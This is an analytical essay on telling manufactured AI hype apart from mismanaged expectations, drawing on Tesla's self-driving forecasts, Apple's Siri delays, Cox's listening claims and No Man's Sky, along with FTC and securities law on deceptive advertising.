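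In October 2026 the appeals court reversed that order because the buyers couldn't show that all of them had seen the statement, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025) reports that Tesla doesn't pay for traditional advertising and reaches customers through its website, events and Musk's social media account. A company that spreads a claim this way may therefore be harder to sue than one that prints it on every box. The buyers have asked the full court to reconsider, Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports.

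### When a missed forecast stops being an honest mistake

One missed date is weak evidence about a forecaster's honesty, but a forecaster can learn from a series of them that the method is probably too optimistic. Suppose a sound method meets its dates 70% of the time and a hopelessly optimistic one meets them 10% of the time. Someone who starts out thinking the two equally likely should, after one miss, consider the optimistic method three times as likely as the sound one (0.9 ÷ 0.3). The ratio rises to nine after two misses and 27 after three.

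Repeated misses on the same project are weaker evidence than independent misses would be, because a single obstacle that everyone underestimated could explain several of them. But a forecaster who has missed five dates because of one obstacle still has a reason to set the sixth much further away, or to give no date at all.

There is decent evidence that Musk believed many of his forecasts. Tesla told Californian regulators that he was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement", which would make his forecasts too optimistic if the early progress came from common cases and the rare ones remained. He has also been too optimistic about things unrelated to AI. In 2017 he forecast that Tesla would soon make 5,000 cars a week, although factory staff had allegedly told him this was unreasonable, and Tesla missed the target, according to Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities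 class action against Tesla* (2021).

That example also counts against Musk, because a manager's mistake becomes less innocent each time he overrules the people who know the details. By about 2020, after the cross-country drive and the million robotaxis had failed to appear, he had good reason to know that his method didn't work. He could still have sincerely believed the next date. But customers were paying thousands of dollars partly because of that date, and an honest seller would have told them how the earlier dates had turned out and what had changed.

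The claims about the present are worse. "Full Self-Driving Capability" was the name of a product on sale, and the hardware claim was about cars that customers were already driving. In January 2025 Musk said that Tesla would have to replace the computers in older cars whose owners had bought the self-driving package. He may not have known this in 2016, when Tesla first made the hardware claim. But Tesla stated a guess as fact for almost eight years, since nobody could have known in 2016 that the hardware was sufficient when no one had yet built the software that would run on it.

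The judge in the DMV case took a harsher view of the names, writing that they followed a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". Someone can sincerely believe a car will drive itself next year and still choose a name that lets customers think it already does.

### No Man's Sky

Developers outside AI overpromise too. *No Man's Sky*, a space exploration game from the small British studio Hello Games, came out in August 2016 after three years of excited press coverage. The studio's software used mathematical rules to generate a universe of 18 quintillion planets. Sean Murray, the head of the studio, described many features in interviews. When interviewers asked whether players could meet, he said they could but almost never would, because the universe was so large.

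Two players did reach the same spot on the first day, and they couldn't see each other. Murray had posted shortly before the release that *No Man's Sky* was not a multiplayer game, but many people had ordered it by then. Other features he had described were also missing, such as classes of spaceship that performed differently. Murray may have planned to include multiplayer and run out of time. Still, his claim about multiplayer is the hardest to excuse, because someone so close to the project should have known well before the final week whether players could see each other.

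In November 2016, the UK's Advertising Standards Authority rejected 23 complaints about the game's page on Steam, an online shop. It accepted that players would come across different things in a software-generated universe, and found that the page's pictures and videos gave a fair impression of the game. The decision didn't cover Murray's interviews, so it didn't settle whether he had misled people.

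Hello Games said little in public for about three months and then began releasing free updates. The first let players build bases. A 2017 update let them see each other as floating balls of light, and in July 2018 the studio added full multiplayer. By 2024 the game's reviews on Steam, once overwhelmingly negative, had become "very positive" overall.

### Why AI promises are harder to keep and to check

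A programmer can add multiplayer to a game and confirm by testing that it is there. Developers can't confirm "Siri understands your personal context" the same way, because people can phrase a request in endless ways and keep their information in hundreds of apps, so there is no complete list of missing cases to work through. Retraining a model to handle one kind of request may also make it worse at another, so developers have to keep testing what already worked.

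AI products often need other people's permission as well. Siri can book a table only if the restaurant app's makers let it, and a driverless taxi needs a permit, whereas a game studio could add multiplayer on its own.

Checking is harder too. Two players needed one attempt to discover that they couldn't see each other, whereas a car can drive perfectly for a month and still be more dangerous than a human driver. If fatal accidents happen at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is about *e*^(−*rn*). To be 95% confident that a car's rate is no higher than *r*, testers need enough accident-free miles to bring that chance down to 5%, which gives

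*n* ≈ 3/*r*.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a single death to show that they were as safe as American drivers, who were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Strictly, the count starts again whenever the developer changes the software. Companies can learn a good deal from simulations and from minor crashes, which are far more common than fatal ones, but they then have to argue that these predict fatal accidents.

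A *No Man's Sky* player who never met a promised creature couldn't prove that it didn't live on one of the game's quintillions of other planets, and the regulator gave Hello Games the benefit of the doubt. An AI company can similarly answer complaints by saying that its assistant usually works and the customer was unlucky. Nobody can test that reply without a published success rate on a stated set of requests.

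Expectations can also rise inside the company that buys the AI, even if the seller does nothing to raise them. Researchers who studied ten customised AI projects at eight Italian firms found that waves of AI hype had inflated managers' expectations. These expectations often clashed with users' concerns and with what the organisation was ready for, which made it harder to complete projects and get tangible results. But shared visions of AI became part of how the firms worked and kept projects going despite limited results.

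Ten projects are too few to show how common this is, but they suggest a problem that honest advertising alone wouldn't solve. A manager who has promised the board an AI transformation has much the same reasons as a vendor to stay quiet about a delay. The staff who will use the system are likely to notice trouble first and have less to lose by admitting it, so a firm could ask them before it commits to a date.

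### Repairing a failed promise

When a company finishes a product late, some customers benefit more than others. Someone who bought *No Man's Sky* in 2016 still had the game when multiplayer arrived two years later, and paid nothing extra for it. A phone wears out and loses resale value while its owner waits. If it lasts four years and the promised feature arrives after two, the owner has that feature for at most half the phone's life.

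Compensating buyers afterward is also difficult. In *Delayed Siri Features Settlement*, Tsai (2026) remarks that $25 isn't much consolation to someone who bought an $800 phone for features that never shipped. He considers a longer return period, but notes that a year later the customer probably no longer has the old phone. A refund would work best if the company admitted the delay early, while buyers could still change their minds.

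Another option is to charge customers for a feature when it arrives. Apple couldn't easily have done this, because it used Siri to sell phones instead of charging for it separately. Tesla could have, since it sold self-driving as an extra. It could have taken deposits and refunded them whenever it missed a date, which would also have given Musk a reason to choose his dates more carefully.

Owners of older Teslas are still waiting to learn what they will get. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that the company skipped a question about upgrading these cars' computers, though it was among the five most popular that shareholders submitted for the October 2026 call. A car bought when the hardware claim first appeared will be more than ten years old by Tesla's latest date.

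## How to tell the two kinds of hype apart

Manufactured hype and mismanaged expectations differ in what the seller knew or cared to find out. Outsiders can't observe that directly, so they have to infer it from what the seller said and did.

### Five tests

1. Does the claim concern the present or the future? A company can check a claim about its current product by trying the product, so a false one means that somebody lied or didn't look. A forecast can be wrong even if everyone was careful.
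2. Did a working system exist at the time? A prototype gives a developer some reason for optimism, but only if it does a version of the thing claimed. Cox's email lists were not an early version of a listening service.
3. What did insiders know? The best evidence is internal test results, engineers' warnings and the instructions given to sales staff.
4. What did they do when somebody contradicted them? They might have corrected the claim, gone quiet, or kept repeating it in private.
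5. Did the product later improve? If it did, the developers were probably trying to build it.

Only what insiders knew bears directly on the definition. The other answers are indirect evidence of what they knew, so adding them up into a score would be a mistake.

A case about vending machines shows what good evidence of a seller's knowledge looks like. The sellers told people that a small sweet machine would earn them about $80 a month. According to Baldock (2005), in *Federal Trade Commission v. Freecom Communications, Inc*, a market surveyor for the sellers testified that the average was "in the low thirties", and an independent operator said he averaged $18. An honest mistake is hard to believe when a company's own figure is less than half the advertised one, provided the people behind the advertisement had seen that figure.

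### Four cases compared

| | Cox's Active Listening | Apple's Siri | Tesla's forecasts | The October 2025 Erdős posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present or future? | Present | Future in June 2024, present in the autumn advertisements | Future, though the product name and hardware claim concerned the present | Present: a result already achieved |
| Working system? | No | A prototype, though accounts differ on how much worked | Driver assistance, but no driverless cars | A useful literature search, but no new proofs |
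| What did insiders know? | The vendor was well placed to know there was no voice data; Cox's knowledge is unclear | A manager described frequent failures in March 2025; earlier knowledge is unclear | By about 2020, that several dates had passed | Bubeck knew GPT-5 had found old papers; Weil's knowledge is unclear |
| Response when contradicted | Took down the website but allegedly kept making the claim to customers | Announced a delay and withdrew the advertisements after several months | Set new dates | Deleted the posts, and some staff apologised |
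| Later improvement? | No | Yes, in a 2026 beta | Partly, in robotaxis with limited routes | Yes, AI soon proved new results |
| Best reading | Manufactured | Mismanaged, with doubts about the later advertisements | Mismanaged at first, much harder to excuse after 2020 | Mismanaged |

Cox is the easiest to classify. It said on its website that it "can now use voice data", as quoted in Gizmodo's *FTC Fines Marketers Nearly $1 Million for Not Actually Listening*, but it had no such ability. The FTC alleges in its complaint that Cox's claims were false or misleading, but not that Cox knew they were, so the verdict in the table is an inference.

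The tests give conflicting results for Tesla. Musk was talking about the future, Tesla had a real product, and that product has improved, all of which suggests honest optimism. Only the series of missed dates suggests manufactured hype, but it deserves more weight than the other evidence because it bears on what Musk had reason to know.

They also conflict over the Erdős posts. Weil announced a finished result that a colleague could have corrected in a minute, which looks worse than a forecast. But he made the claim where mathematicians were bound to see it, and experts would have exposed a deliberate lie within hours, so carelessness explains the post better. The deletion is little evidence of honesty, since a liar might also delete a post that people were ridiculing.

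A seller's public response can also mislead. Cox's sales presentations weren't public, so anyone who saw only its website come down would have credited the company with correcting itself quickly.

Later improvement in the product is the weakest evidence of the five. Language models began solving Erdős problems soon after the false announcement, but that doesn't show what Weil believed in October, only how quickly the models were improving. A fraudster can also use money raised with a lie to build the product, then describe the lie as a bold vision.

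### How a forecast becomes a deception

An advertisement that starts as an honest forecast can become a lie. Suppose a firm advertises in January that its note-taking app will transcribe phone calls by June, and its engineers think the chance of that is 80%. On 1 April the engineers report that their design has failed and the chance is now 5%, but the managers leave the advertisement up. If 1,000 people subscribe each month, 3,000 subscribe while the forecast is honest, and another 3,000 subscribe by the end of June, after the managers have stopped believing it.

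All 6,000 customers saw the same words and lost the same amount. The firm deceived the later 3,000, and it also wronged the earlier ones by not telling them in April that what they were waiting for was not coming.

If the engineers' report never reached anyone who could stop the advertisement, the firm has a communication problem and the hype is still a case of mismanaged expectations. If the managers told the engineers to stop sending reports, the hype is manufactured from then on, because the managers had decided not to care whether the claim was true.

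Apple and its shareholders are arguing over this kind of date. A complaint filed by the law firm BLB&G (2025) quotes Apple as promising new Siri abilities "over the next year" or "in the coming months". *Apple Sued by Shareholder Over Delayed Siri Features Allegedly Lowering Stock Price* (2025) reports another shareholder's allegation that Apple "lacked a functional prototype". If true, that would make the forecast much less reasonable.

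Apple has asked a judge to dismiss the shareholders' fraud claims, according to MacRumors' *Apple Asks Judge to Toss Fraud Claims Over Siri AI, Epic Compliance* (2026). 9to5Mac, citing Reuters, reports that Apple argues there is no proof it knew in June 2024 that the features would take longer than expected. KTMC, a law firm that represents investors, says both sides have finished their written arguments on the request.

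Even if Apple is right about June 2024, that doesn't show what its managers knew the following January, when the advertisements were still running. A company can make this easier to judge by deciding in advance what results would lead it to withdraw a claim. For instance, Apple could have written down in September that it would stop the Siri advertisements if the features still failed more than one request in 20 by Christmas. Managers who ignore such a rule can't easily say later that they hadn't noticed the problem.

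### What US law requires

American consumer law mostly does not distinguish between sellers who lie and sellers who are sincerely too optimistic. Under its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) looks for a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, on a point likely to affect the consumer's decision. It does not list intent as a requirement. Baldock, writing for a federal appeals court, wrote that the law's main purpose is to protect the public, not to punish the wrongdoer.

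The FTC (1984) also requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for factual claims. It decides how much evidence is enough by considering, among other things, the harm a false claim would do, the cost of testing the claim and what experts in the field would expect. A claim that software can spot tumours therefore needs much better evidence than a claim that it can sort emails.

A developer might test transcription software on his own staff, find it 95% accurate and advertise that figure to everyone in good faith, even though customers with other accents get 80%. The FTC could find the advertisement deceptive, because a test on a few colleagues is not a reasonable basis for a claim about all speakers. His honesty would not be a defence, and Troutman's *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026) tells company lawyers that "We thought it used AI" doesn't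 work either.

A reseller that repeats a vendor's false claim can be liable in the same way, even if it believes the claim. Frankfurt Kurnit distinguishes vendors that supply the false statements, as MindSift did, from those that sell a tool others might misuse, as Rytr did.

An investor in the transcription company would have a harder case, because investors suing for securities fraud generally have to show that the developer knew the figure was wrong or was reckless about it. For forecasts by listed companies, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 requires proof of actual knowledge, and suitable warnings can also protect the company. These protections don't cover false statements about what a product already does. They also don't apply to private startups, so Nate's founder couldn't rely on them.

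| Legal action | Does the seller's state of mind matter? |
|---|---|
| FTC order to stop a deceptive advertisement | Generally no |
| FTC claim for refunds after such an order | Yes, a reasonable person must have known that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent |
| False-advertising suit by a competitor | Not for showing that the advertisement was false or misleading |
| Investors' fraud suit over a statement of fact | Yes, knowledge or recklessness |
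| Investors' fraud suit over a listed company's forecast | Yes, actual knowledge |
| Criminal fraud charge | Yes, intent to defraud |

The refund rule has become more important since 2021, when the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency couldn't use its usual shortcut for recovering money through the courts. One remaining route, Section 19 of the FTC Act, applies the higher standard in the table unless the seller broke a specific FTC rule. TechFreedom, a think tank, opposed giving the agency an easier route. Its *Letter to Sens Cantwell and Wicker re 13b Reform* (2021) argued that Congress deliberately set the "dishonest or fraudulent" standard because "unfair or deceptive" is too vague a basis for making companies pay. An honest seller may therefore still face an order against the advertisement, but the seller's honesty can affect whether customers get their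 money back.

The FTC will also act against a seller's opinion if the seller doesn't honestly hold it or if listeners reasonably take it as a statement of fact, and it generally treats expert opinions as factual. So "I think it will be ready next year" is riskier for the head of the company building the product than for a journalist. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) advises companies to separate statements about work in development from claims about what a product does now, which need existing evidence.

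Puffery, or vague praise, is usually legal under both consumer and securities law. If the developer had advertised "transcription you'll love", nobody could sue over its handling of accents. But vague praise loses this protection when it supports a specific false claim. The FTC once refused to treat "electronic miracle" as puffery because a television antenna seller had used the phrase alongside grossly exaggerated claims. Cox's line about "black magic" would probably not have counted as puffery either, because Cox went on to say that the magic was AI.

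The FTC also holds sellers responsible for a false meaning that reasonable customers could take from a claim, even if the claim has another meaning that is true. If a company advertises an "agent" and buyers reasonably expect a product that can make its own decisions, the company can't excuse the claim by explaining later that it meant a fixed script.

The law also requires an advertiser to have evidence for a claim when the advertisement runs. An advertiser that had none broke the rule even if a later test supports the claim, though the FTC may then decide not to sue or may ask for a narrower order.

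The two lawsuits against Apple show how much the standards differ. Troutman notes that the phone buyers' case rested on early advertising, not on a claim that the technology was fictional, while the shareholders have to address what Apple knew. Troutman also says the buyers' $250 million settlement "demonstrates" that early marketing creates legal exposure. This slightly overstates the point, because Apple settled without admitting wrongdoing and no court decided whether the advertisements were illegal.

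### Can anyone apply the distinction?

Intent is rarely visible, and the same evidence can fit both kinds of hype. If Willison is right that Cox's marketers got carried away by a metaphor, their slides would look just as they would if the marketers had planned to lie.

This is a good reason to leave some cases undecided, as the table does for parts of Apple's and OpenAI's conduct, but not to abandon the distinction. Courts regularly infer knowledge from documents, and the evidence is sometimes very strong, as with the hidden dashboard that prosecutors describe at Nate. Consumer law sensibly avoids the question where it can, because a customer shouldn't have to prove what a founder knew to get a false advertisement stopped.

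Some founders also believe claims that nobody else at their company believes. Investors tend to fund passionate people, so they may select founders who have persuaded themselves. But a founder's faith is usually about the future. A founder can sincerely believe that software will soon complete every purchase while knowing that contractors do it today. A founder who avoids finding out who does it today doesn't care whether the claim is true, and the definition of manufactured hype already covers that.

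Entrepreneurs' idealistic statements are harder to classify when they are neither honest estimates nor plain inventions. Some researchers call these "near-lies". For example, a manager who tells customers that a feature is "on track for June" probably makes them think the chance of a June release is about 90%. If her engineers say 85%, she is being honest, and if they say 5%, she is lying. If they say 50%, she is somewhere in between, and no definition will make that case clear.

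The case is borderline, but the exaggeration can still be measured. She conveys 40 percentage points more confidence than she has, and she could close that gap by telling customers that the date is uncertain. If she would mind customers seeing the engineers' estimate, she probably knows that her wording is misleading them.

### Does sincerity matter if the incentives are the same?

Bender and Hanna give little weight to whether the seller is sincere, and a liar and an optimist do have the same incentives to exaggerate. Regulators might therefore change those incentives and ignore the seller's motives.

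Contracts that pay only for measured results would reduce both kinds of hype, but a seller who manufactures hype would respond differently to not being paid than one who mismanages expectations.

Fraud calls for punishment on top of refunds because it can remain profitable if refunds are the only penalty. Suppose a fraudster sells $1 million of a worthless service and has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught. If he only has to refund customers when caught, he expects to pay back $100,000 and keep $900,000. To make the scheme unprofitable, the authorities would have to take more than $10 million when they catch him, or send him to prison.

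Suppose an honest developer's accuracy figure has a 30% chance of being wrong, and customers would lose $1 million if it were. A proper test costs $50,000. If she has to refund every customer she misleads, skipping the test would cost her $300,000 on average, so she saves money by running it. Refunds alone are enough to make testing worthwhile, as long as customers notice the failure. If only one case in ten came to light, her expected refund would fall to $30,000, which is less than the test costs. She would then need another reason to test, such as a rule requiring her to keep the results.

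Punishing a developer for an honest error as harshly as a fraudster could make advertising worse. If she risks a $10 million penalty, she may stop publishing accuracy figures and switch to "transcription you'll love", which is legal and impossible to check. The risk could also discourage her from admitting a mistake early, when customers can still cancel. A lighter penalty for companies that correct their claims promptly would encourage them to admit errors. It would do little to help a fraudster, because he can't correct his claim without losing the business.

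The outcomes of recent FTC cases vary considerably. *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (Krawiec, 2026) reports judgments of more than $20 million against Click Profit and its co-defendants, which falsely claimed to use advanced AI and engaged in other deceptive practices. AccessiBe, which the agency accused of misrepresenting how well its AI tools could make websites meet accessibility guidelines, agreed to pay $1 million. Workado paid nothing for its 98% accuracy claim but must have evidence for any such claim in future.

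These amounts don't measure how dishonest each company was, since they also depend on its sales, its ability to pay and which rules it broke. But Workado's order is close to what a careless developer needs, because a company that has to test its detector before advertising it will find out whether its accuracy figure is wrong, regardless of what its managers believed last time.
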